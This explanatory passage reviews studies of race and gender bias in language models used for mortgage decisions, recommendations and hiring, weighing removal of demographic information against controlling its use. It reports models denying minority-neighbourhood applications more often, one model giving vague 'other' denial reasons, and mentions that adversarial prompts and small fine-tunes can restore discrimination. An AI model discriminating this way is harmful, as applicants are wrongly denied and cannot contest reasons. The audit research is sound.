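Three of the four models denied the version from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often. One was Llama-3.1-8B, which had treated Black and white names equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's test. In New York, it denied 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but only 34.0% of the same applications when they listed a white neighbourhood. Instructions against discrimination had inconsistent effects. Telling this model to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

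The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied the minority and white versions about equally often but gave different reasons. Among applications from a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave the reason as "other" for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones. Applicants can do little to correct or contest such a vague reason.

The gaps may be larger than they would be in practice. The public data contain no credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that the models were not trained on. Still, they found these differences from outputs alone. A wider audit of decisions and reasons can therefore reveal problems that equal approval rates hide, without access to activations.

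### Remove the information, or control its use?

One view is that full removal is the only lasting protection, because information that a model does not use now can still affect its decisions later. The steering results support this view, and Tripathy and Buckmann also found that adversarial prompts and very small fine-tunes could make the mortgage model discriminate. The studies of gender found a similar weakness in fine-tuning for fairer answers, since stereotypes returned when the model was given a hostile instruction or a new last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann do not call for full removal. They recommend that auditors test a model's activations and its resistance to attack as well as its outputs, and they leave open whether removal would harm useful abilities.

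The opposing view is that recoverable information is harmless if decisions don't use it, and that a model sometimes needs it. This view relies on the equal approval rates, the evidence that models can encode a property without using it, and Shan and Mueller's selective edits. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) add evidence that too little awareness of race can do harm. They asked Llama 3 70B to assign the words "black" and "white" to pairs such as "revolver" and "wallet". The version trained to be a safe assistant gave "black" the negative word 91.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the version without that training. In a smaller Llama model, safety training had made the activations for "black" and "white" represent colours more than races. Inserting activations that clearly referred to race reduced the negative pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, perhaps because the model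 then recognised a sensitive subject. But some of the original pairings may have been about colour, not race, and the task is very different from a lending decision.

Removal can also make outputs less equal, even when it makes a model's activations for different groups more similar. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend films, books and games to users with the same history but a different stated gender, age or race. The change in a model's activations only weakly predicted the change in its recommendations, with average rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.22. Projecting out a gender direction in Qwen3-32B made the activations for women and men almost eight times as similar, but the difference between their film recommendations rose from 0.359 to 0.764 on a scale where 0 means identical lists. The edit may have made the recommendations less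 stable in general. Karvonen and Marks's gentler shift to a midpoint did make hiring decisions more equal.

The case for removal is stronger when embeddings are shared. Once a hospital or company releases its vectors, it cannot control what recipients do with them. A recipient who infers a patient's treatment or race from the vectors has already caused the harm that removal is meant to prevent, even if the original model makes equal decisions across racial groups.

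For deployed decisions, controlling how the model uses race is usually a better-supported aim than removing it. A lender controls the model, the prompt and the information in each application, and it can compare approvals and reasons across groups. Removal also offers limited lasting protection, because someone who can retrain the model can teach it to discriminate again using the names and neighbourhoods still in the applications. Removal could help more against people who can change only the prompt. For example, deleting a gender direction reduced Llama's stereotypes under a hostile instruction. A lender that relies on equal outcomes should therefore repeat its audit whenever the model or prompt changes, and the audit should vary neighbourhoods and other clues to race as well as names.
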